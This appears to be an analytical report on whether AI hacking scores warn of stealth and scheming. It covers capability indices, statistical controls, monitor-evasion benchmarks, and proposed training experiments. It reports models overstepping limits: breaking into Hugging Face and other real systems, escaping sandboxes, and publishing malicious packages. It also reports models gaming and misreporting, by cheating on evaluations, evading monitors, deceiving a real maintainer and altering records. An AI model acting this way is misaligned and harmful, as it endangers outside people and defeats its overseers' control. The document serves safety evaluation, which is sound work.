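A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Models that have taken several tests make it possible to place the benchmarks on one scale. For instance, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini with an index of about 142, a score of 78% on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath. The model has only one capability value, so the fit attributes the gap between its scores to differences between the benchmarks. Once enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, we can compare a model that took only hard tests with one that took only easy ones.

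Epoch AI's scale uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI scores only models with at least four benchmark results. It reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 7 points corresponds to roughly six months of progress.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an index of 155 should score 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%.

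### The cyber index

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for single fields. For maths or software engineering, the method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only that field's benchmarks. The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI first fits a new joint model that includes 34 cyber benchmarks to estimate their difficulties and slopes. It then estimates each model's capability from the cyber results.

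To continue the example, suppose the invented benchmark is a hacking test and the model with a general index of 155 scores 77% on it instead of the predicted 62%. Solving the equation for C gives the capability that would normally produce that score:

> C = D + ln(0.77 / 0.23) / a = 150 + 1.21 / 0.1 ≈ 162

The model's cyber index is 162, so its cyber residual is about 7 points. When there are several hacking tests, the cyber index is the value of C that best fits all of them. The subtraction is only approximate for real models, because the published general scores and the cyber scores come from separate fits.

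It helps that the general index contains so few cyber tests, because an index that included hacking would subtract part of the skill the evaluator is trying to isolate. Krakauer's results show how strong this effect can be. After removing the general component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the leftover scores were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all 10, and took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But if the component is an equally weighted average of the tests, each model's leftover scores must add up to zero, so a model that scores above expectation on one test must score below it on others. With five tests whose leftover scores vary equally, that alone forces the average correlation to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. Krakauer's component weighted the five tests almost equally, so this arithmetic explains nearly all of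 the negative average. The differences between individual pairs, whose correlations ranged from −0.80 to +0.59, may be real.

### Seven months ahead of which trend?

In June 2026 Epoch AI used an early version of the cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, to test whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. Epoch estimated that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber scores since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). The Mythos Preview estimate is for the version that Anthropic gave to partner companies in April. An earlier internal version was close to GPT-5.5, which partly explains why some commentators thought the two models were equally good at hacking.

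A model can be ahead of the cyber trend without having a positive cyber residual. Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with what one would expect from its release date, whereas a residual compares it with what one would expect from its general capability. If Mythos Preview was also 7 months ahead of the general trend, its cyber residual would be about zero. If it was 2 months ahead on general capability, about 5 months of its 7-month cyber lead would be specific to hacking. The uncertainty is also large compared with the differences that matter, since an interval of 3 to 13 months is about 12 points wide at 14 points a year.

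The cyber index also cannot show whether hacking has improved faster than general capability over several years. Suppose every model's hacking ability had grown twice as fast as its general ability. Scores on hacking tests would then rise unusually steeply from one model to the next. The joint fit gives each model a single capability value, so it would account for the steep rise by giving the hacking tests steeper slopes. When the method later used those slopes to estimate capability from hacking scores, it would divide out the extra growth. The cyber index would rise at the same pace as the general one, however fast hacking had actually improved. Epoch AI warns against such comparisons for this reason. The index can still reveal a one-off jump, or a family of models that moves from below expectation to above it in one field.

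Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. We would need such a scale to say that one model was a bigger leap than another. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, but that follows from the equation it chose. A different equation would space the models differently, so their order is more trustworthy than the distances between them.

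### Partial correlation

The correlation between the cyber and stealth residuals is called a *partial correlation*. There is no need to calculate the residuals one by one, because three ordinary correlations are enough:

> partial correlation = (r_cs − r_cg × r_sg) / √((1 − r_cg²) × (1 − r_sg²))

Here r_cs is the correlation between cyber and stealth, r_cg the correlation between cyber and general capability, and r_sg the correlation between stealth and general capability. The product r_cg × r_sg is the cyber–stealth correlation that general capability would produce on its own. The numerator subtracts this product from r_cs, and the denominator rescales the result to run from −1 to 1.

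As an invented example, suppose that cyber scores correlate with general capability at 0.90 and stealth rates correlate with it at 0.85. General capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.765 between cyber scores and stealth rates.

| Raw cyber–stealth correlation | Partial correlation | Variation in stealth explained by general capability alone | Explained after adding cyber scores |
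|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 72% | 73% |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 72% | 82% |

At a raw correlation of 0.80, the cyber score is nearly useless to anyone who already knows the model's general capability, but at 0.90 it removes about a third of the remaining uncertainty about stealth. Both correlations look impressive, and a small sample could hardly distinguish them.

The result is also very sensitive to the other two correlations. If stealth correlated with general capability at 0.80 instead of 0.85, a raw correlation of 0.80 would leave a partial correlation of 0.31. If stealth correlated with general capability at 0.90, the partial correlation would be −0.05. No existing study of stealth can measure any of these correlations to within 0.05.

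The interval around a partial correlation is calculated as for an ordinary correlation, except that controlling for one variable reduces the effective number of models by one, so the standard error is 1/√(n − 4). With 12 models, the 95% interval around 0.59 runs from about −0.02 to 0.88, so an evaluator could find a seemingly substantial link and still be unable to rule out that general capability explained all of it. The study would need about 22 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.59, and more than 300 to detect one of 0.15. For the seven Claude releases, a partial correlation of zero would have an interval from −0.81 to 0.81.

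Controlling for other influences can greatly reduce a correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models' accuracy on a general knowledge test with their scores for cultural sensitivity, in ten languages. The correlation was 0.84, and subtracting each model's average and each language's average reduced it to 0.23.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study to the one an evaluator would need. They ran up to 22 models on four safety tests for AI agents and calculated partial rank correlations that controlled for general capability, measured by the average of two knowledge exams. An early look at seven models suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour in other agents' records and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the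 18, a quarter had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. The comparison of hacking and stealth has the same small sample size, with seven Claude releases.

After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between three of the safety tests and success at ordinary customer-service tasks. They could have reliably detected only partial correlations above about 0.62, so they could have missed links of the size that an early-warning study would look for. Models that did less of what they were asked on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, also resisted jailbreaks better, and this link remained large after the adjustment, with a partial correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. But both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the link partly reflects overlapping content.

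The same could happen with hacking and stealth, because LinuxArena's hidden tasks are technical. An evaluator should therefore calculate separate partial correlations for the completion rate and the unflagged share.

### Choosing what to control for

Wang and colleagues point out that their knowledge exams don't measure tool use or planning, so their results are adjusted only for knowledge. This would be a serious gap for hacking and stealth, because both require planning ability, which would remain in both residuals.

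An evaluator can also control for too much. Software engineering is a large part of hacking, so controlling for an index made mainly of coding tests would remove some of the hacking skill along with the general capability. The evaluator could report the result after controlling for a broad index such as Epoch's, and again after adding a separate score for non-security agentic work. If hacking scores still correlate with stealth scores after the first step but not the second, the likely explanation is that both skills depend on long-range planning. A developer could then get the same warning from an ordinary agentic benchmark, which would be cheaper and safer to run than a hacking test.

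A curved relationship with general capability can also create a false link between cyber and stealth scores. The method above assumes that both rise in a straight line with general capability, but scores on hard exploit tests and stealth tests stay near zero until models are strong and then climb quickly. If both scores were exactly the square of general capability, neither would contain any information beyond it. But a straight line would miss both curves in the same way, so the two sets of residuals would be identical up to scale and the partial correlation would be 1. Replacing the scores with ranks removes this problem, because all three rankings would be the same and the residuals would be zero. It also answers much of Lewis's objection, since ranks don't depend on the distances between models. However, ranks discard the size of a jump like Mythos Preview's.

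Differences in how companies train their models may also affect the residuals. Wang and colleagues found, in a larger set of 41 models, that models with similar knowledge scores differed considerably in safety depending on which company had made them. If one company trains its models heavily on both hacking and long unsupervised work, its models could have high residuals on both tests even if the two were unrelated among every other company's models. Plotting the residuals with a different colour for each company would be the quickest way to see this.

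### Errors in the general score

Noise in the *control* usually makes the partial correlation too high, whereas noise in the cyber and stealth scores shrinks the correlation between them, as explained earlier. The evaluator subtracts only the effect of measured capability, so any real capability that the measurement missed stays in both residuals, where it looks like a shared skill.

The effect can be large. Suppose again that cyber and stealth correlate with *true* general capability at 0.90 and 0.85 and have nothing else in common, so the correct partial correlation is zero. The table shows the partial correlation an evaluator would find at different reliabilities of the general score.

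| Reliability of the general score | False partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 0.58 | 0.58 |

The two lowest reliabilities come from real data. Federiakin (2025) estimated them in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* for a general score based on six benchmarks and 1,543 models. The reliability was 0.58 with raw scores and 0.79 after a correction for guessing. With raw scores, an evaluator could report a partial correlation of 0.58 when the true one was zero. Testing more models would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

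Epoch's index is probably more reliable than that for well-tested models, because it uses more benchmarks. But reliability also depends on how much the models' scores differ. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147, with a 90% interval about 3 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1 point. With that error, reliability would be about 0.99 if the scores of the models in a study had a standard deviation of 10 points. If the models were all close to the frontier, with a standard deviation of 3 points, it would be about 0.90. Early warning mostly concerns models near the frontier, where controlling for general capability works worst.

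If the evaluator knows the reliability, ρ, a correction is possible:

> corrected partial correlation = (ρ × r_cs − r_cg × r_sg) / √((ρ − r_cg²) × (ρ − r_sg²))

In the more promising of the invented results, observed correlations of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 gave a partial correlation of 0.59. The corrected value is 0.36 if the index's reliability, ρ, is 0.90, and zero if ρ is 0.85. The correction is only as good as the estimate of ρ, so the evaluator should report a range of values. Stating how low ρ would have to be for the link to disappear would also let readers judge whether the index is likely to be that unreliable.

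### What a bifactor model would add

A *bifactor model* estimates everything at once, instead of calculating a general score and then treating it as exact. It splits each test score into three parts:

> score = (general loading × general factor) + (group loading × group factor) + error

The general factor affects scores on all the tests, while a group factor affects only tests of one kind. Here, one group would contain several hacking tests and another would contain several stealth tests. The textbook version assumes that group factors are uncorrelated, but the evaluator would drop that assumption for these two and estimate the correlation between them. This correlation would measure the same thing as a partial correlation, but with the noise in individual tests separated out. The model would also show which hacking tests depend mainly on the general factor and which depend on something specific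 to hacking.

Existing data suggest that a single factor doesn't fully explain benchmark scores. Federiakin fitted a one-factor model to the scores of 3,792 openly available AI models on six benchmarks. Every benchmark loaded heavily on the factor, but the misfit was 0.30 on a standard measure where anything above 0.08 counts as poor. Some pairs of benchmarks were still correlated after accounting for the factor. The remaining correlation between a school maths test and a broad knowledge exam was 0.40, probably because the exam contains maths and science questions. Hacking skill could also leave a correlation that large between tests that draw on it.

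Federiakin decided against adding more factors, partly because nobody had a theory of what they should be. For hacking and stealth, there is a theory to test but hardly any data. Haznitrama and colleagues used only benchmarks with results for more than 100 models, which they considered necessary for a valid factor analysis. Published stealth rates measured with the same monitor and prompt search cover six or seven models, all from one company. Evaluators could estimate the general and hacking factors now, from the many models with ordinary benchmark scores, and add stealth rates as they are published. But the estimated correlation between the hacking and stealth factors would still depend almost entirely on the few models tested for both.

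## Using models with little cyber training as a comparison

Published stealth rates cover too few models to separate hacking skill from general capability by statistics alone. Another approach is to check whether a model with little cyber training is also bad at hiding. The best candidate is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvement. If hacking and covert action rely on the same adversarial skill, Opus 5 should be worse at hiding than other models of equal general capability.

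### Opus 5 exploited flaws less well than Mythos 5 but hid no worse

In July 2026, Opus 5 scored level with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Opus 5 was also nearly as good as Mythos 5 at getting partial control of Firefox, but much worse at turning that control into a full exploit.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index | 162.1 | 161.3 |
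| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| SHADE-Arena stealth rate, reasoning visible | 4–5% | Near zero |
| LinuxArena stealth rate, monitor reasons step by step | Below 1% | Zero |

Opus 5 was worse than Mythos 5 at exploitation but not at stealth. This suggests that stealth depends on general capability rather than on an adversarial skill shared with exploitation, but the evidence is weak because Mythos 5's stealth rates were already so low that Opus 5 could hardly have done worse. Opus 5's small lead on SHADE-Arena also means little, because the benchmark has 24 tasks, and a model that always succeeded unnoticed on one task and never on the others would score 4.2%.

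The comparison also favours Opus 5, because the table gives Mythos 5's rate with the standard prompt, not the 9.2% it reached with a better one. A fairer comparison would use the version of SHADE-Arena with hidden reasoning, where Anthropic measured 14.4% for Mythos 5, which leaves room for a weaker model to score lower. But even this version has too few tasks. If stealth fell in proportion to full Firefox exploits, Opus 5 would score 8.5%. With each task counted as one trial, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points, larger than the 6-point difference. Anthropic could miss a substantial shared skill with a test of this size.

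General capability can't explain the biggest difference in stealth among these three models. Mythos Preview was much stealthier than Opus 5 on both tests, despite having a nominally lower general-capability index. Opus 5's index was the highest Anthropic had measured by July, though by a margin well within the error. Exploit development can't explain the difference either, because Mythos 5 was a better hacker than Mythos Preview. Hiding therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, probably involving control of written reasoning.

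### Other differences between Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's statement about Opus 5's training doesn't specify how much cyber training Mythos 5 received, so the size of the difference is unknown. Opus 5 could still have learned about hacking without deliberate cyber training, because it trained on public internet data, which presumably includes plenty of security writing, and on synthetic data from other models. It is also far better than Opus 4.8 at exploit development. Opus 5 is therefore only relatively weak at exploitation, which makes it a poor substitute for a model that can't hack.

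In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi suspects that size explains much of the exploit gap, reasoning that larger models gain most on the hardest and most complex tasks. Opus 5 would then mainly show the effect of smaller size. thezvi also points out that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours. A lack of hacking knowledge should have hurt it at two hours as well, so this looks more like a weakness in long, difficult work. However, Opus 5 is also the faster model, which helps under a short time limit.

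The two models may be less closely matched in general capability than their index scores suggest. The 95% intervals run from 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and from 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5. If the errors are independent, the true difference could range from about 5 points in Mythos 5's favour to 7 points in Opus 5's. Anthropic recalculated the index in September with more benchmarks, and Opus 5 remained slightly ahead, at 160.7 against 159.5.

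Other tests give mixed results on which model is stronger. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench, where a model has to find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers solved. But an early version of Opus 5 did much worse in a small trial that gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. thezvi objects that a sensible user would have stepped in. Still, if Opus 5 is weaker on long, unsupervised projects, part of its exploit gap is not due to cyber training.

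**Training on written reasoning.** Technical errors exposed a small fraction of Mythos 5's written reasoning to the training process. This could have taught the model to control what it writes, which would help it hide. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview's, or slightly easier, so any effect was probably small. Any effect would also have made Mythos 5, the better hacker, stealthier, and so made it look more likely that hacking and stealth draw on a shared skill.

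Alignment training can lower a stealth rate by making a model decline the hidden task. Anthropic says Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model it tested. When AISI gave models a partly finished record in which they had already begun to undermine safety research, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 13.6% of cases and Opus 5 in 0.1%. Mythos 5 also attempted SHADE-Arena's hidden task in nearly every run. If Opus 5 declined half of its hidden tasks, a 4–5% stealth rate would mean it succeeded unnoticed in 8–10% of those it attempted. Correcting for unwillingness would therefore make Opus 5 look stealthier, which would further weaken the case for a shared skill.

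Opus 5 could also have scored lower on cyber tests because it was unwilling to game them. Anthropic audited 350 Opus 5 transcripts from cyber and AI research tests and found 16 in which the model saw a way to gain points but decided that this would be gaming the test. That is under 5% of the transcripts, far too few to explain a 36-point gap on Firefox 147.

### Sonnet 5 and models specialised in hacking

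Anthropic did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cyber tasks either. The model produced no full exploits on Firefox 147 or ExploitBench, and the monitors flagged every hidden task it completed on LinuxArena in June. Both explanations predict these results, because Sonnet 5 is a weaker model overall. Anthropic did not calculate an index for it. The company also flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy, which could have affected several abilities at once.

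Comparing Sonnet 5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, is more useful. Sonnet 5 is clearly better at coding and professional work, but its CyberGym score fell from 65.2% to 52.7%. Its stealth rate on SHADE-Arena stayed in line with earlier Sonnet models in every condition, so stealth did not rise with general capability or fall with the CyberGym score. But both models score near zero when the monitor can read their reasoning. Sonnet 5 also did slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 on exploit development, so an evaluator who used ExploitBench instead of CyberGym would conclude that cyber ability had risen.

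Sonnet 5's OSS-Fuzz results are hard to compare with those of Opus 4.8 because Anthropic's system cards contradict each other. Sonnet 5 found flaws at 54.5% of the entry points. The Sonnet 5 card reports that Opus 4.8 failed to find a flaw at 38.5% of them, while the Opus 5 card reports that it found one at 38.5%. Sonnet 5 was therefore either slightly worse or considerably better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws. The contradiction also makes it unclear how much discovery improved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

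Models with extra cyber training would provide the opposite test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scores well above GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, so the two would make a good pair if they share the same base model, but OpenAI does not appear to have published stealth or sabotage results for the cyber version. A higher stealth rate would not necessarily show a greater ability to scheme, since a specialised version may simply refuse less, as Booz Allen found. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models differ only in their safeguards, so they can't be used for this comparison.

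### Training copies of one model

A controlled experiment would remove most of these confounds. A developer would make three groups of copies of one model, train the first on hacking tasks and the second on ordinary coding tasks, such as fixing bugs, and leave the third unchanged. It would then run the same stealth tests on all three groups, with the same monitor and equal effort spent searching for prompts.

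The coding group matters most, because without it the developer couldn't tell whether a gain came from cyber training in particular or from extra practice at long technical tasks. The starting model should therefore solve the cyber and coding training tasks equally often, and the two sets should take similar numbers of steps. A program should grade both sets. The developer should use copies of the model without harmlessness training, so that differences in willingness don't affect the results.

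The hacking tasks should not reward the model for avoiding detection. Otherwise the cyber group would be practising stealth directly, and a gain would show only that practising stealth improves it. A fourth group could train on the same tasks with a penalty for setting off alerts, to test whether learning to evade network defences also helps a model evade an AI monitor.

The table assumes that the developer measures completion and concealment separately.

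| Stealth results after training | Most likely explanation | Value of cyber scores as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber group gains most, and the monitor misses more of its completed tasks | Hacking practice teaches concealment | They warn of something general benchmarks would miss |
| The cyber group gains most, but only by completing more tasks | Hacking practice teaches techniques useful for sabotage | They warn of more competent sabotage, not better hiding |
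| The cyber and coding groups gain equally | Any hard technical practice helps | A coding benchmark would work as well |
| Neither group gains | Stealth depends on something neither kind of training provides | They add little to a general capability score |
| The cyber group gets worse | Hacking practice makes a model more conspicuous | They mislead when a developer trains heavily on hacking |

The fourth result would count as evidence only if the cyber group's exploit scores rose by at least as much as the gaps between released models' scores. Otherwise, the developer might have trained the group too little.

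Each group would need several copies, because two training runs with the same data can produce somewhat different models. If stealth rates within a group had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, including measurement error, the developer would need six or seven copies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Repeating the stealth test thousands of times on one copy would measure that copy precisely but would not show how much another copy might differ.

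The starting model also needs a stealth rate above zero, or small gains might not show up. Small open models would be cheap and relatively safe to train, but most would probably not meet this requirement. A model as stealthy as Mythos 5.1 would be far more informative, but only its developer could run the experiment, and the training would improve the hacking skills of a model that is already good at hacking.

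The closest published experiment is Anthropic's June test of Mythos 5. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on successful attempts from an early version of its LinuxArena test, then measured stealth on SHADE-Arena, which it had kept out of the training. The stealth rate rose significantly from near zero, though by less than with the better prompts. The fine-tuned model also declined the hidden task more often. Practice on one stealth test therefore improved results on another, so the two probably share some skill. The experiment included no hacking tasks, so it is no evidence that hacking practice would have the same effect. But since direct practice at stealth raised the rate to less than 9.2%, the experiment suggests that the indirect effect of cyber training could easily be only a few points.

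Anthropic could run a smaller version with Opus 5 by training some copies on exploit development until they matched Mythos 5, and others on equally hard coding. All the copies would start with the same size and alignment training. The monitor caught nearly all of Opus 5's completed LinuxArena tasks in July, so the test could register a large improvement in concealment. If the cyber copies matched Mythos 5 at exploit development and the monitor still caught nearly all their completed tasks, that would be much stronger evidence against a shared skill than any comparison between released models.

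## Separating what a model can do from what it tends to do

Every cyber score and stealth rate compared so far comes from a test in which evaluators told the model what to do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network because AISI gave them that objective, and Help Net Security notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A model with no unintended aims would have done the same. If an honest model and a scheming model of equal skill would both score high, the score can't be used to tell them apart. A schemer might deliberately underperform on a hacking test, which would make a very high score slightly more likely to come from an honest model.

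To learn what a model tends to do, evaluators have to observe it in situations where it could misbehave and nobody has asked it to. AISI considers measuring these tendencies a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what models can do. One difficulty is that a model's tendencies change with the situation. In AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research of its own accord. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6 did.

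### Cheating on hacking tests

Hacking tests can themselves provide some of this evidence, because a model can try to get the flag by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported how often this happened. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model tried to reach its goal through an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read each run's reasoning and actions, and AISI checked the monitor against examples people had identified by hand. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

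The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models cheated: GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs (67 out of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating rate. For example, Mythos Preview is far better than Opus 4.7 at exploit development but cheated slightly less.

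Five models are too few to rule out a correlation between capability and cheating. Even if the observed correlation were zero, its 95% interval would run from about −0.88 to 0.88. The difference between companies is clearer, with average cheating rates of 12.7% for the OpenAI models and 8.5% for the Claude models. If each model had 475 independent runs, that gap is more than three times its standard error, while the gaps between models from the same company could all be due to chance. This fits AISI's view that a developer's training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect how often its models cheat.

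Asking the models afterwards was unreliable. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its own. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons before each action, so missing reasoning doesn't mean it was hiding anything. But AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

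Cheating can also inflate cyber scores. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of challenges honestly, and cheats in 12% of its runs, always on challenges it would otherwise fail. If half of those attempts work and nobody notices, the model scores 46%. An equally skilled model that never cheats scores 40%, so the 6-point gap comes entirely from the first model's tendency to cheat. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to prevent this, and says no successful cheating has inflated its published results, to the best of its knowledge. It adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of Sol.

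The simplest correction is to count a successful cheat as a failure. That can make the score too low, because the model might have solved the challenge honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Closing the shortcut and running the challenge again is better, though it takes more work.

Differences in willingness could make hacking and stealth scores correlate even if the underlying abilities don't. A model that will do almost anything to finish a task may cheat its way to a higher cyber score and also attempt every hidden task in a stealth test, while a more scrupulous model scores lower on both. Mythos 5 attempted the hidden task in nearly every SHADE-Arena run, and it was also the worst offender in the incidents described below. An evaluator should therefore record how often each model cheated and how often it declined a hidden task, then check whether the correlation holds among models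 with similar rates.

### Sandbox-breaking fell while hacking improved

Anthropic's tests of about 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox measure a similar tendency, because a model that stayed within the boundary usually could not complete the task. Anthropic also built a CTF challenge, based on a real incident, that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. It measured how often models took a severely harmful action in that challenge. The table shows both results next to the models' exploit scores.

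| Model | Full exploits on ExploitBench, out of 410 runs | Used credentials or files outside the sandbox | Severely harmful action in the CTF replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 132 | 39% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | – | About 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 222 | 21% | About 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Near the maximum | 3.1% | – |

Across the three Mythos models, hacking skill rose while sandbox-breaking fell, most likely because Anthropic changed its training. Help Net Security reports a sandbox-breaking rate of 3.3% for Opus 5.5, almost the same as for Mythos 5.2, although Opus 5.5 rediscovered noticeably fewer known vulnerabilities. Sonnet 5.5 had a rate of 5.1%. So models of the same generation behaved similarly despite differences in hacking skill.

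Mythos 5.2 was also more suspicious of tests than Mythos 5.1, which could explain some of the fall from 21% to 3.1%. To explain all of it, suspicion would have to have stopped Mythos 5.2 in about 85% of the scenarios where Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox (1 − 3.1/21). That seems like a lot, but the published figures don't rule it out. The downward trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

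### The incidents of 2026

In several cases, models attacked real systems during hacking tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark by getting the answers. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that a later investigation found the campaign lasted more than four days and also compromised accounts on four other services.

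Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to carry out the attack should have surprised nobody, because expert assessments and several cyber benchmarks already suggested that frontier models with their safeguards off could do so. It treats the models' choice to carry out the attack as a separate matter. In this case, cyber scores gave early warning of the ability but did not indicate when a model would use it without permission.

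In the four incidents with Claude models, the prompts said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic describes what followed:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target.
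- An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its assigned target shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

AISI's incident came from a single hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July, deliberately allowing internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

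Mythos 5 and Sol could both consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate network, according to Epoch AI. But Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for Sol. If the runs were independent, a gap this large with Mythos 5 higher would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. They were not fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The comparison still suggests that models with similar hacking skill can differ a lot in what they tend to do.

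How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six of those runs, or about 0.004%. In Anthropic's replication, which combined a real temptation with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 misbehaved about 80% of the time. Neither figure measures a model's overall propensity to misbehave, because the first mostly reflects how rarely a run offered both an opportunity and a reason, and the second applies to a situation that Anthropic built to offer both.

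### What the investigators found about motive

In July Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

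The best evidence of bias comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the same material one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but usually failed to do so during the task.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. In some replays, it added stronger signs of a real network at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

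AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers condensed the record of the run into a summary, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

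Five other models, including Sol and Opus 4.8, also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would do harm. Opus 4.8 is much worse at exploit development than the Mythos models, so this inconsistency is not limited to the models that are best at hacking.

This kind of motivated reasoning does not seem to increase consistently with capability. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Mythos 5 showed it more often than Anthropic's less capable models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than every other model they tested, including Mythos 5.1, which is a better hacker.

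### What they found about concealment

The two investigations differ more on concealment. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, evade oversight or coordinate with other agents. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 deceived people, and when someone publicly challenged its contribution, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Thubron quotes AISI as saying it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person in the real world.

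However, the people Mythos 5 deceived were outsiders, not its developers or overseers, and AISI does not report that the agents hid their activity from the evaluators. AISI says none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack its systems. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

Weaker evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was not fully open with its operators either. When Anthropic paused replays and asked whether the model's actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged that they might 13% of the time, or 27% when the question was framed as a private note that operators would not read. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity detected a signal meaning roughly "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. These tools can produce false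 readings, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own.

### Reckless task pursuit or an early sign of scheming?

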